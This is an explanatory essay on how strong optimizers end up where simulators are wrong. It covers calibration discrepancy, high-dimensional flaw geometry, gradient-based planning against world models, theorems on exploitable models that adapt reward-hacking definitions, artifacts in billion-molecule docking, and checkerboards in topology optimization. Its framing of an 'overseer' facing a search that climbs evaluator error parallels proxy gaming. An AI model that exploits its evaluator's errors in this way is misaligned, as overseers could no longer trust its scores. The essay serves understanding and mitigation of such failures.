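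A strong search often selects a design unlike any that has been tested, and for such a design it matters whether the simulator's error came from a wrong parameter or from missing physics. Correcting a parameter improves predictions for new designs too, but a correction for missing physics, learned from the tested designs, may not carry over. O'Hagan points out that far from the data, the Gaussian process has no information about the discrepancy, so the prediction is just that of the calibrated simulator. The corrected score of a sufficiently novel design is therefore roughly its uncorrected score, and the stated uncertainty, although larger, may still be too small.

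For the simple machine, the straight line fitted with unlimited data up to x = 4 predicts 3.4 units of work at x = 6, but the machine delivers 3.0. At x = 20 the line predicts 11.3 and the machine delivers 6.5. The machine's output can never exceed 13, while the line rises without limit. A designer that maximizes predicted work will push x as high as it is allowed to, and the error will grow as x increases.

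Solving this problem requires more information about the discrepancy δ. In the simple machine, O'Hagan required δ to be zero with zero slope at zero effort, and to become more negative as effort increases, which any engineer would accept for friction losses. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency only with realistic priors of this sort. *Posterior Geometry and Identifiability in Multi-Response Bayesian Calibration* (2026) adds that measuring several outputs can help, because a single set of parameters must then fit all of them.

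*Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (Li and Xiong, 2026) makes the problem identifiable by fixing in advance the average discrepancy over chosen regions of the input space, using zero where nothing better is known. It reports accurate predictions for the mirrors in chip-making machines at temperatures far beyond the training data, so extrapolation can work when the assumption suits the system. But an average discrepancy of zero means that the simulator, with the right parameters, is correct on average over the region. Although that may be reasonable for a heated mirror, an overseer cannot take it for granted in a region where a designer has just found surprisingly high scores.

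When there are few real measurements, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. *Discussion: Expert Assessment of Model Discrepancy*, a page in the documentation for the software package mogp-emulator, recommends relying on experts' subjective beliefs in that case. Experts can often say that a simulator leaves out friction and which way this biases the result, but they are much less likely to have a useful prior about a bug that nobody has noticed.

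The claim that shrinkage fails under strong search is therefore too broad. An overseer who shrinks scores using an error model based on ordinary designs will overestimate the champion if the search reaches designs with large positive errors that the model omits, and if those errors raise the designs' scores above all others. A Bayesian with the right error model would not make this mistake. But the overseer cannot learn that model from simulated scores, and can learn it from real tests only for designs like those tested, unless they already know something about how the simulator errs elsewhere.

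## How does a search end up where the simulator is wrong?

A search has at least four ways to reach designs that the simulator overrates. It can score so many candidates that some are flawed by chance, follow the slope of the simulated score, breed new candidates from those that already score well, or move to designs unlike any that people have used to check the simulator. Real searches usually combine several of these.

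### More candidates

If a fraction p of all designs is flawed and the designer draws N designs independently, the chance that at least one of them is flawed is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

For small p, this probability reaches one half at about N = 0.7/p and 95% at about N = 3/p. Only the product of p and N matters, so if developers make flawed designs ten times rarer, they can search ten times as many designs before reaching the same risk.

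The formula also limits what clean validation tests can prove. If the overseer tests n random designs and finds no flaw, the flaw's true frequency could still be as high as 3/n at the usual 95% confidence, because a flaw that common would escape all n tests about 5% of the time. A thousand clean tests therefore can't rule out a flaw that a search through another thousand designs would have a 95% chance of hitting, and most searches are far longer than the validation that precedes them.

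Still, random drawing finds rare flaws slowly. If one design in a million is flawed, the designer needs about 700,000 draws for an even chance of finding one. A search that uses the scores may need far fewer.

### How far away is a rare flaw?

Suppose a design has 1,000 adjustable parameters, scaled so that each follows a standard normal distribution across random designs. Random designs then form a cloud around a central design whose parameters are all zero. Suppose also that the simulator's flaw covers everything beyond a flat boundary (a half-space), and that one millionth of random designs fall there.

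Whether a design is flawed depends only on how far it lies from the center in the direction of the boundary. For a random design, that distance follows a standard normal distribution, however many parameters there are, and exceeds 4.75 with a probability of one in a million. The boundary is therefore 4.75 from the center. A typical random design is much farther from the center, at √1000 or about 31.6, because small deviations in a thousand parameters add up.

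So a step of 4.75 in the right direction enters the flaw, while random designs almost never do, even though they are more than six times as far from the center. In 1,000 dimensions, nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to the right one, so a random step of length 4.75 typically moves the design only 0.15 towards or away from the boundary. If the right direction involves all the parameters equally, the directed step changes each of them by only 0.15 standard deviations.

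The designer can also start from a random design. Half of all random designs are within 4.75 of the boundary, and moving a typical one into the flaw increases its distance from the center from 31.6 to 32.0. Since random designs' distances from the center have a standard deviation of 0.7, an overseer who looks for designs unusually far from the center would not notice the change.

The designer still has to find the direction towards the flaw. If the error grows steadily in that direction and outweighs the changes in true value, the designer can find it by changing one parameter at a time and seeing how the score changes, which takes 1,001 runs. But if the error is zero up to the boundary and then jumps, as it may with a software bug, the scores outside the flaw don't show where it is, and the designer can find it only by chance.

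Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the same geometry to explain why image classifiers fail on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause a mistake. For a flat boundary, the distance from an image to the nearest error is −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where σ is the standard deviation of random noise added to each pixel value, μ is the fraction of noisy copies the classifier gets wrong, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. Each image in the CIFAR-10 collection contains 3,072 numbers, so a typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the original, more than 20 times as far.

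Real classifiers don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula fits. For each test image, they compared the noise level that produces a 1% error rate with the distance to the nearest error that a gradient-based attack could find. Most images from several classifiers lay close to the predicted line. A handwritten-digit classifier trained to resist attacks was an exception, because it had become robust to small deliberate changes but no better at handling random noise.

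One of their results holds for a flaw of any shape. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, among all regions that hold a given share of the cloud, a half-space has the largest median distance from a random point. Any flaw that holds one millionth of the designs is therefore within 4.75 of at least half of them. The central design may be further away. For example, if the flaw consists of all designs more than 35 from the center, the central design is 35 away from it, but a typical random design is about 3.4 away.

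This makes it plausible that a rare flaw is close to almost any starting point, but it doesn't show whether a search will find the short path to it. It also assumes that designs can change by arbitrarily small amounts, which is true of a wing's shape but not of a molecule.

### Following the slope

Many simulators and nearly all learned surrogates can return the gradient of the score, which is the direction in which the score rises fastest. Since S = V + e,

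∇S = ∇V + ∇e.

A designer that follows the gradient of S therefore climbs the error as well as the true value.

This alone does not make shrinkage fail. Suppose the true value V and the error e are both linear functions of the parameters, with slopes a and b in perpendicular directions. When the designer follows the gradient of the score, a fraction a²/(a² + b²) of the gain is true value. Across random designs, the variance of V is a² and the variance of e is b², so this fraction equals the factor k. An overseer who estimated k from random designs would therefore correctly predict the true value of the gradient-built design, even though its error is entirely systematic.

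Shrinkage fails when the true value levels off and the error does not. If the optimum is smooth and not at the edge of the allowed range, the slope of V is zero there and ∇S equals ∇e, so the designer's next step gains score only from error. Suppose the true value falls by x²/2 at a distance x from the optimum, while the error rises by 2x. The score then peaks at x = 2, where it is 2 higher than at the optimum and the true value is 2 lower. If the error curves upwards faster than the true value curves down, the score has no peak and the search continues until it reaches some other limit.

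*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) measured prediction error during planning with a world model, a neural network that predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. A planner used the model to choose actions that would take an object through a simulated maze to a goal. The paper compared the predicted distance to the goal with the distance when the plans were run in the maze simulator itself. When the planner followed gradients, the predicted distance shrank but the distance in the simulator didn't, so the gap grew as the optimization went on. The cross-entropy method, which samples action sequences and uses no gradients, showed practically no gap.

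Gradient-based planning may end up where the model is wrong for either of two reasons. Gradient steps may lead to states that were not in the model's training data, or the model's predictions may vary so unevenly with the actions that the planner gets stuck where they are wrong. Retraining the model on the simulator's results for the planner's own action sequences did not improve planning. Retraining it on small changes chosen to maximize its error improved planning enough to match or beat the cross-entropy method. This favours the second explanation, although those changes may also have exposed the model to unfamiliar states.

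In *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case. Their planner adjusts the intermediate states of a plan as well as the actions. For three states far from the goal, they show that a tiny step along the gradient gives a nearly identical state from which the model predicts reaching the goal in one step with zero action. They compare this to adversarial examples and report that the optimizer can do it from any starting state. Gradients with respect to the actions behaved more reasonably, so they kept those and blocked the gradient through the states. How easily a search exploits a model can therefore depend on which inputs the designer may adjust.

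### Breeding from a flawed design

An evolutionary search needs no gradient. It scores a population of designs, keeps the best as parents and makes the next generation from altered copies of them. The first design to benefit from a simulator error still has to turn up by chance, but after that the search makes more like it.

Suppose a population of 1,000 contains a single flawed design. In each generation, the search keeps the 100 best designs and makes ten variants of each. The flaw raises a design's simulated score enough that the search picks flawed designs before any others, and 80% of their variants inherit it. The number of flawed designs then grows from 1 to 8, 64, 512 and 800 over four generations, which take 4,000 simulator runs. If one in 100,000 randomly drawn designs has the flaw, collecting 800 of them by random drawing would take about 80 million draws.

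The flaw spreads only if variants inherit it. In this example, a flawed parent must produce more than one flawed variant on average, so more than one in ten of its variants must keep the flaw. A sharp corner that the mesh handles badly survives most small changes to the rest of the part. An error that depends on an exact combination of several dimensions usually disappears when the part changes slightly, so the search may lose it as soon as it finds it.

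If the flaw adds the same amount to the score of every design that has it, the search then selects the flawed designs with the highest true value, and the champion improves again. If the amount depends on how sharp the corner is, the search also selects for sharper corners, and the overstatement keeps growing.

In either case, a value of k that the overseer measured on random designs no longer describes the population. However, real tests can easily detect the takeover. Four in five designs in the last generation share the flaw, so testing three picked at random from that generation would almost certainly reveal it.

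Adaptive search doesn't always lead to exploitation. The cross-entropy method also keeps the best samples and draws new ones near them, yet it showed practically no gap in the maze. But this is only one task, and there may have been no large simulator flaw that the method could reach.

### Unfamiliar designs

People optimize to improve on what they have, but designs much better than existing ones are rare in the data. If performance is normally distributed, only about seven of 5,000 random designs lie more than three standard deviations above the average. A surrogate trained on those 5,000 has only about seven examples of excellent designs to learn from, and a designer that looks for anything better than those seven relies on extrapolation.

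In *HFORD*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) design the tiny coils that serve as inductors on millimeter-wave chips. An optimizer may choose a coil that meets its target according to the surrogate but not in a full electromagnetic simulation, even if the surrogate was accurate on held-out test designs. They call this an "optimization illusion" and say it happens outside the training data, especially near the limits of achievable performance. In their illustration, the predicted and simulated curves have similar shapes, but the peak has shifted far enough to miss the target. They do not report how often this happens or how large the error usually is.

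A physics solver depends less on examples, since it computes from equations that also apply to new designs. But its developers chose the mesh and which effects to omit with certain designs in mind, and an optimized shape may be the first for which an omitted effect matters.

In *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion*, Luna Gutierrez, Gundecha and colleagues (2026) design the laser pulses that compress a fuel pellet, using surrogates trained on a million runs of a simulator called LILAC. In one experiment, they described each pulse by 12 parameters and optimized these directly against a surrogate. This often produced pulses outside the surrogate's training distribution, where its predictions were unreliable.

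They then tried to improve 60 pulses that already performed well. A generative model proposed 20 variants of each, and they chose the variant with the highest predicted energy yield. The chosen variant had to stay within the original energy budget, resemble the original pulse in its frequency content and have a predicted yield at least 10% higher. In LILAC, the chosen pulses from a diffusion model gained 17.74% on average, and 86% of them gained more than 10%. Those from a second type of generator gained only 2.79% on average. If all of the second generator's pulses met the 10% condition, the surrogate overstated their average gain by more than seven percentage points, even though the search stayed close to known designs. In both cases LILAC takes the place of a real experiment, since nobody has fired these pulses at a pellet.

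Staying close to known designs therefore helps but isn't enough. In the example with 1,000 parameters, the flaw is 0.15 standard deviations per parameter from the central design, so no reasonable test for unfamiliar designs would flag it.

### Reversed preferences

The cases so far depend on particular errors. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a theoretical paper from the University of Edinburgh and Stanford, considers whether any imperfect model can be safe. In its sequential decision problems, a policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a transition model gives the probability of each next state. The value J of a policy is its expected total reward, discounted by a factor γ per step.

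The paper calls two transition models T and T′ exploitable, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

If T is reality and T′ is the simulator, the simulator ranks the policy that is worse in reality above the better one. The definition adapts one that Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022 for reward hacking, where the dynamics are right but the reward function is wrong. The theorems leave out two uninteresting cases: models under which all policies have the same value, and pairs of models that rank all policies identically.

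The first result covers the set of all non-stationary policies, whose rules may change from one time step to the next. On this set, every remaining pair of models is exploitable. The proof blends policies so that, under both models, a blend's value is the weighted average of the values of its parts. Suppose two models rank some policies differently but never in opposite orders. Then some policies A and B must tie under one model while A scores higher under the other. Blending into B a little of a policy that scores higher under the first model puts B ahead under that model, and if the amount is small enough, A stays ahead under the second. If no policy scores higher under the first model, blending a worse one into A has the same effect. The resulting reversal can be arbitrarily small.

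For policies that don't change over time, the main theorem requires only that the set of policies contain an open set, meaning some policy and all sufficiently small variations of it. If the gradients of the two value functions point in different directions at some policy, then some direction raises one value and lowers the other, and a short step each way gives two policies that the models rank in opposite orders. If the gradients point the same way throughout even a small region, the two models must rank all policies identically, because each value is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities and its behaviour in a small region determines it everywhere. The theorem also applies to the set of all near-optimal policies, so an overseer can't avoid it by excluding poor ones.

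A fixed list of candidates contains no open set. For reward functions, Skalse and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, a finite set of policies always allows some proxy reward that ranks the policies differently from the true reward without reversing any preference. The 2026 paper shows that this guarantee does not carry over to transition models. Its counterexample has two states and three policies. One policy earns the full reward at every step, one earns nothing, and the third earns something in between, whatever the transition probabilities. All transition models therefore rank the three policies in the same order. The guarantee fails because no two models disagree, which also means that none of them can be exploited in this case. The paper leaves open which finite sets do allow a harmless disagreement.

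### From a reversal to a loss

An optimizer won't necessarily choose the worse member of a reversed pair. In the straight-line example with a = b, moving in some directions raises the score and lowers the true value, as the theorem implies. But the designer moves in the direction that raises the score fastest, and along that path the true value rises by 0.71 per unit of distance.

The definition also doesn't separate a flaw from noise. In the base case, which has only random error, the simulator ranks a quarter of random pairs of designs in the wrong order. By this definition it is exploitable many times over, yet a longer search still finds better designs and shrinkage predicts their value correctly.

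A reversed pair can also cause little loss. One exists even among policies whose true value is within ε of the best, but choosing the wrong member of that pair loses at most ε of true value. The paper acknowledges that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety, and therefore introduces ε-exploitation, which requires the two models to rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε.

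This version has a positive result. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference between the two models' next-state probabilities for any state and action, measured as total variation distance. The effective horizon is h = 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that count. No reversal larger than ε is possible as long as h is at most the safe horizon

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

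The proof uses a bound on the difference between a policy's values under the two models, B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ). No reversal can exceed B. If no score is wrong by more than B, the policy with the highest score is at most 2B worse than the best policy. B therefore also limits the overseer's loss, which the definition of ε-exploitation alone does not.

| Largest model error δ | B for a horizon of 10 | B for a horizon of 100 |
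|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.83 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 90.8 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 99.0 |

The highest possible value equals the horizon, so a model that is never wrong by more than 1% gives a useful guarantee over ten steps but almost none over a hundred.

δ is the error at the worst state and action, not the average error, which makes the guarantee hard for an overseer to rely on. If a simulator is exact except in one state, where a bug makes it predict an impossible outcome, then δ = 1 and the guarantee is practically useless, no matter how rarely random policies visit that state. The theorems also assume finitely many states and actions, so they do not directly cover designs with continuous dimensions.

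The bound is tight in the worst case, but actual reversals can be much smaller. The paper computes the largest reversal for two exploitable pairs of models with three states and a horizon of 10. It is 0.66 for the pair with δ = 0.81, against a bound of 8.79, and 4.35 for the pair with δ = 0.64, against a bound of 8.52. The less accurate model produced the smaller reversal, so even an overseer who knew δ exactly could not tell from δ alone which simulator was more dangerous.

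## What happened when drug-docking searches grew from millions to billions of molecules?

The simplest kind of search scores every candidate on a fixed list and doesn't use the results to choose new ones. Drug docking mostly works this way, and its lists have grown several thousandfold since 2016. When the scoring program stays the same, only the number of candidates can change the outcome, so docking shows how rare flaws in the program affect a search as its list grows.

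### How docking works

Many drugs work by settling into a pocket in a protein and blocking it. A docking program starts from the protein's three-dimensional structure and tries a molecule in the pocket in many positions and shapes. For each combination, it estimates a binding energy from the electrical attraction, the closeness of the fit and the energy needed to strip away the surrounding water. The best estimate is the molecule's simulated score, and the true value is how strongly the molecule binds in a laboratory test.

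Most of the evidence comes from Brian Shoichet's group at the University of California, San Francisco, and its program DOCK. In one large run, DOCK tried each molecule in about 3,400 orientations and an average of 235 shapes. It spent about two seconds of processor time on each molecule, which is only enough time for a crude calculation of the physics.

The molecules come from suppliers' catalogues. In 2016 chemists could buy about 3.5 million molecules from stock. Suppliers now also list molecules that nobody has made but that they can make to order. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* (Mailhot, Holland and colleagues, 2026) puts the number listed at close to 100 billion, with more than 4 trillion others available on demand. Laboratory budgets have not grown to match. The chemists, the overseers here, usually order between a few dozen and a few hundred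 molecules from the top of the ranking.

### Better scores and a strange top hundred

In 2023 the San Francisco group reported how library size affects docking scores. It docked 344 million molecules against the D4 dopamine receptor, over 1.3 billion against the sigma-2 receptor and over 1.6 billion against the serotonin receptor 5-HT2A. From each library it then drew 30 random subsets at each size, from 100,000 molecules up to about a billion where the library was large enough, and examined the 5,000 best scores in each subset.

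Those scores improved by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in library size and showed no sign of levelling off. That is faster than in the base case, where scores follow a normal distribution and each tenfold increase brings a smaller gain than the last. An exponential tail would produce steady gains like these. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the long tail consists of good fits or large errors.

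The single best molecule in each subset behaved differently. Its score improved faster and faster as the library grew, and pulled away from the rest of the top 5,000. When the chemists inspected these molecules, they found artifacts, molecules whose high scores came from gaps and approximations in the scoring. The kind of artifact depended on the protein:

- For D4, many were strained. The molecule fitted the pocket only when twisted into a shape that costs a lot of energy, and the score did not charge enough for the twist.

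- For sigma-2, some had too low a penalty for losing their surrounding water.

- For sigma-2 and 5-HT2A, some had wrong electrical charges on their atoms, and others were wrong tautomers. Tautomers are forms of the same molecule that differ in where a hydrogen atom sits, and the program had docked a form that the real molecule does not normally take.

In a search of 1.3 billion molecules against sigma-2, over 98% of the 100 best-scoring molecules were artifacts, modeled as the wrong tautomer. Artifacts almost disappeared beyond the top 100,000.

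The group distinguishes these artifacts from decoys, which are much more common. The program evaluates decoys properly, but with enough error to rank them too highly. Decoys are spread fairly evenly through the ranking, whereas artifacts are rare and concentrated at the top. This is close to the distinction between random error and flaws. Decoys produce the ordinary optimizer's curse, which shrinkage can allow for, while artifacts resemble the hypothetical bug that adds 10 to the score of one design in 100,000.

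The usual checks miss these artifacts because they test too few molecules. Before a large screen, chemists test the docking setup on known binders mixed with a few thousand molecules that probably don't bind. An artifact that turns up once in 100,000 molecules will rarely be among them. Chemists can fix a scoring flaw once they find it, but the next protein may expose a different one.

### A fixed number of tests

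The group's illustration also uses a rate of one artifact in 100,000 molecules. At that rate, a library of a million molecules contains 10 artifacts and a library of a billion contains 10,000. If the artifacts outscore every other molecule, they take 10 of the top 100 places in the small library and all 100 in the large one.

The proposed remedy is to choose which molecules to order from across the ranking, not just from the top 100. The chemist takes 20 molecules from each of five ranges: 1 to 100, 101 to 1,000, 1,001 to 10,000, 10,001 to 100,000 and 100,001 to a million. In the group's simulations with large libraries, this cut the share of artifacts among the 100 picks from 100% to between 25% and 50%.

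Those simulations let some artifacts score no better than good molecules. The worst case, in which every artifact outranks everything else, is easy to work out by hand:

| Molecules docked | Artifacts in the library | Artifacts in the top 100 | Artifacts in 100 spread picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 million | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 100 | 40 |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 100 | 60 |
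| 10 billion | 100,000 | 100 | 80 |
| 100 billion | 1 million | 100 | 100 |

Each tenfold increase in library size fills one more range of ranks with artifacts, so using fixed ranges only postpones the problem. Ranges defined as fractions of the library would move down the ranking as the library grows, which would keep the share of artifacts in each range constant.

Spreading the picks also has a drawback if lower-ranked molecules are worse. For D4 and sigma-2 the drawback is probably small. Chemists had tested about 500 molecules from across the score range for each receptor, and the share that bound rose as scores improved, then levelled off. On that plateau, a slightly worse score makes little difference to the chance of binding. But the plateau can be narrow. For the enzyme AmpC, Mailhot and colleagues place its start at about the best-scoring 1 in 250,000, or the top 4,000 in a library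 of a billion. At least 40 of the 100 spread picks would rank below those 4,000.

Spreading does nothing about the decoys, as the group itself points out.

### Rescoring with a second method

The other remedy is to score the top molecules again with a different method. If an artifact scores well because of a gap in one scoring function, a function with different gaps should give it an ordinary score. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024), from the same group with collaborators, tried this with methods that treat the water around the molecule differently than DOCK does. *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024), a post on the drug-discovery blog Practical Fragments, gives many of the paper's numbers.

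The group had already docked 1.71 billion molecules against AmpC β-lactamase, a bacterial enzyme that destroys penicillin-like antibiotics, and tested more than 1,400 of them. When it rescored the tested molecules with a fast method called FACTS and plotted the new scores against the docking scores, most of the real inhibitors fell in one cluster. The 268 molecules outside it included 262 that had shown no activity even at 200 micromolar. Rescoring before the tests could have flagged these 268, almost a fifth of the molecules tested, and dropping them would have raised the success rate by about a fifth.

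A pattern found in old data may not hold in new data, so the researchers also ran a prospective test. They took 128 untested, very high-scoring molecules from the same screen, sorted them with FACTS and had all of them made.

| Verdict of FACTS | Molecules tested | Active at 200 micromolar |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected artifact | 39 | 0 |
| Not suspected | 89 | 51 |

A split this clean would almost never happen if the verdicts were unrelated to activity. None of the 39 suspects tested succeeded, but the true success rate among suspects could still be as high as 7 or 8%, so the filter may occasionally discard a good molecule. In the older data, FACTS flagged one potent binder in each of three of the nine other sets of tested molecules. Decoys also remain after the artifacts are removed, since 38 unsuspected molecules failed.

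Methods that used more computation were not always better filters. A slower method called GBMV caught at most 24 of the artifacts and wrongly flagged 9 real inhibitors. The slowest method, absolute binding free energy perturbation, simulates gradually removing the molecule from the pocket. It caught 37 artifacts and flagged no real inhibitors, so it performed about as well as FACTS but used much more computation.

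Rescoring depends on the two methods making different errors. If both start from the same wrong tautomer, for example, the second may well repeat the first's error. So far the group has tested the filter only on hits from DOCK.

AI models that predict the joint structure of a protein and a molecule might also provide a check on docking scores. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* compared two of them with docking on 1,293 tested AmpC molecules, of which 247 were inhibitors. Docking scored a random inhibitor better than a random inactive molecule 76.5% of the time, compared with 68.1% for Boltz-2 and 60.5% for AlphaFold 3. Docking did best even though chemists had picked all these molecules for their good docking scores, which normally makes it harder for docking to tell inhibitors from inactive molecules. Boltz-2 is therefore a poor replacement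 for the docking score on this enzyme, but it might still work as a filter for artifacts, since it's more important for a filter's errors to differ from docking's than for its ranking to be better.

### Hit rates rose all the same

When a docking screen against the enzyme AmpC grew from 99 million to 1.7 billion molecules, laboratory results improved, whereas they might be expected to worsen if artifacts took over the top of the ranking. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (Liu, Mailhot and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 1,521 molecules from the larger screen, compared with 44 from the smaller. The hit rate, meaning the share of tested molecules that inhibited the enzyme, doubled. The inhibitors were also more potent, and there were fifty times as many of them, mostly because 35 times as many molecules were tested.

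The doubling is uncertain because the baseline hit rate came from only 44 tests, too few to measure it well. When Liu and colleagues drew smaller samples from their 1,521 results, the hit rate stabilized only in samples of several hundred molecules or more.

Mailhot and colleagues provide better evidence, from a library of 13.2 billion molecules. In their summary, they report hit rates of 2%, 25% and 37% for the screens of 99 million, 1.7 billion and 13.2 billion molecules. The rise from 2% to 25% is far more than a doubling, so they must count hits differently from Liu and colleagues, and 2% of 44 molecules is only one molecule. A more informative comparison matches 187 molecules from the largest library with the 187 best-scoring tested molecules from the 1.7 billion screen. In the first group, 27 molecules inhibited AmpC at 13 micromolar or better, compared with 11 in the second. If both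 groups had the same underlying hit rate, a gap this wide would arise less than one time in a hundred.

The newer campaign differed from the older one in docking against one shape of the enzyme instead of four, and the chemists had gained experience with AmpC in between. They also know this enzyme unusually well. There is less evidence from other proteins, but it supports the same conclusion. In *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, a screen of 2.6 billion molecules found more potent binders than a screen of 7 million, but the researchers had tested only 34 molecules from the smaller screen and call it underpowered.

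### Why both findings hold

The chemists never chose molecules to test by score alone. Mailhot and colleagues say they closely followed the earlier campaign's selection method. AmpC almost exclusively binds negatively charged molecules, so they considered only those. In the screen of 1.7 billion molecules, over 96% of the 727 molecules in the top-scoring group were negatively charged, and most of the rest were artifacts, which this rule removes.

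In the library of 13.2 billion molecules, 50,165 passed the score threshold. The chemists discarded those with too many hydrogen-bonding groups that had no partner in the pocket, leaving 46,746. They sorted these into 6,941 clusters of similar molecules, dropped clusters that resembled known inhibitors and inspected the remaining candidates by eye. They chose 303, of which the supplier made 241, about one in 200 of the molecules above the threshold. A hit rate measured this way measures the whole procedure of docking, filtering and human judgement, so it is weak evidence about the molecule with the best raw score.

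Rank, which Mailhot and colleagues express as a fraction of the library, explains the rest. Their rule of thumb from earlier campaigns is that hit rates are highest from about the top 1 in 100,000 upwards, but artifacts begin to appear above the top 1 in a million. The useful band between these ranks holds about 900 molecules in a library of 99 million and about 15,000 in one of 1.7 billion. Chemists testing 1,500 molecules can therefore take them all from this band in the larger library, but in the smaller one they would have to go further down the ranking and accept worse candidates.

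A chemist who always orders the 100 top-scoring molecules, however, gets only one from beyond the 1 in a million mark when the library holds a million molecules, but gets all 100 from beyond it when the library holds a billion. The larger library improves the pool as a whole but makes the top of the list much worse.

This matches the earlier example with the rare bug, where the expected true value peaked at a score of about 6.5 and then collapsed, so the best choice scored below the champion. The band's boundaries are approximate. In the sigma-2 screen, artifacts became rare only at rank 100,000, or about the top 1 in 13,000, although other filters would have removed many of them.

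Human selection was also far from perfect, since all 268 outliers that FACTS identified had passed it. The hit rate still rose because the outliers were too few to cancel the gain from better candidates. Sindt, Bret and Rognan (2025), who were not part of the group, compared eight rescoring methods on ten hit lists from very large screens. They also write that studies using such screens consistently report higher hit rates and more potent molecules, and that an efficient way to sort the millions of potential hits afterwards is absolutely necessary.

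### Searching without docking everything

Docking every molecule becomes impractical beyond a few billion, so chemists have begun to use searches that choose which molecules to dock next based on earlier scores. Mailhot and colleagues' method, ChemSTEP, first docks a random sample of the library. It then selects up to 100 high-scoring molecules that differ from each other as much as possible, docks the remaining molecules most similar to them, and repeats these two steps.

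In the AmpC trial, ChemSTEP started from a random 1% of the 13.2 billion molecules. After 22 rounds it had docked another 27 million, or 0.21% of the library, and had found about 84% of the molecules above the score threshold. The researchers could check this figure because they had separately docked every negatively charged molecule in the library.

A faster search of this kind reduces the computation needed to find high-scoring molecules but doesn't change which molecules score highly. ChemSTEP still counts a molecule as a success if the scoring function overrates it. The AmpC trial is weak evidence of how many artifacts the method would collect, because the researchers gave a prohibitively bad score to every molecule without a negative charge. They estimate that ChemSTEP could search a trillion molecules in less than a month on 5,000 processors. *Artificial intelligence and ultra-high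 performance computing methods and experiments for drug discovery*, a review of the field, uses a false-positive rate of one in a million as an example. At that rate, a trillion molecules would include a million false hits.

More encouragingly, the molecules that ChemSTEP found in its early rounds had a higher rate of potent inhibitors than the full set of 241. Mailhot and colleagues suggest that large families of similar high-scoring molecules, which the search reaches first, are more promising than isolated ones. Scoring errors might also be more common among isolated high scorers, but the trial did not test this, and molecules in the same family can share an error too.

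## What have engineering optimizers found in their simulators?

A docking program works through a list, but most engineering optimizers use each score to decide what to try next, so they can build up a feature that the simulator overrates. In the 1990s, engineers worked out exactly how this happens in one case, which involves no random numbers, machine learning or especially long search.

### Checkerboards

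Topology optimization is a method for choosing where to put material in a part. The engineer specifies the available space, the loads, the supports and the amount of material, for example enough to fill half the space. The program divides the space into small squares, called finite elements, and searches for the arrangement of solid and empty squares that deforms least under the load.

Choosing between solid and empty for thousands of squares at once is hard, so most programs let each square have any density ρ between 0 and 1. A popular method called SIMP then discourages in-between densities by giving them only ρ^p times the stiffness of solid material, where p is greater than 1. With p = 3, a half-dense square uses half the material of a solid one but has only one eighth of its stiffness. This is an inefficient use of material, so the final design should consist of solid and empty regions.

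Programs of this kind often filled part of the design with alternating solid and empty squares. *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization* (Sigmund and Petersson, 1998) reports that people first took these checkerboards for some sort of optimal microstructure. Díaz and Sigmund (1995) and Jog and Haber (1996) showed that the solver was miscalculating their stiffness.

In a real checkerboard, the solid squares touch only at their corners. These contacts have no width, so they give way under almost any force, and the sheet has practically no stiffness. A simulation with the simplest finite elements calculates the movement of each element's four corners and interpolates everything in between. Where two solid squares meet diagonally, the program treats their shared corner as a perfect joint. It misses the severe local stretching that would occur there because each element can deform only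 as a whole.

A short calculation gives the size of the error. If the checkerboard is stretched evenly, so that every corner point moves in proportion to its position, every solid square carries the same uniform stress. The forces from the two solid squares at each corner point cancel, so the points stay where they are. Because half of the squares carry the full stress and the other half carry none, the program gives the checkerboard half the stiffness of solid material in every direction. No real material that is half empty can be that stiff in every direction. Parallel bars, for example, can reach that stiffness along their length, but they have none across it.

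With p = 3, the solver therefore rates a checkerboard four times as stiff as half-dense squares that use the same amount of material. An optimizer that maximizes stiffness will fill whole regions with checkerboards. Random designs would hardly ever reveal the problem, because a given four-by-four patch of randomly filled squares would form a checkerboard only about once in 33,000 times.

Elements with eight or nine points reduce the error itself. They can deform unevenly near their corners, which lowers the computed stiffness of a checkerboard. Sigmund and Petersson caution that under SIMP this prevents checkerboards only if p is small enough, below 2.29 in one example. A larger p probably lowers the computed stiffness of half-dense material so much that a checkerboard scores higher even when its stiffness is only slightly overestimated. These elements also take considerably more computing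 time.

A filter changes the search instead of the solver. The program decides where to add material by computing each square's sensitivity, which is how much the objective would change if that square became denser. The filter replaces this number with a weighted average over the square and its eight neighbours. Adjacent squares then get similar values, which keeps the program from filling one and emptying the next. Sigmund and Petersson call the filter very efficient, but they object that people who use such methods get the pictures they want to see without knowing which mathematical problem they have solved. The solver would also still overrate a checkerboard if somebody submitted one, because the filter only keeps this search from building it.

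Many commercial programs automatically smooth the final picture, which hides the checkerboard but doesn't correct the wrong stiffness. Sigmund and Petersson advise against this smoothing.

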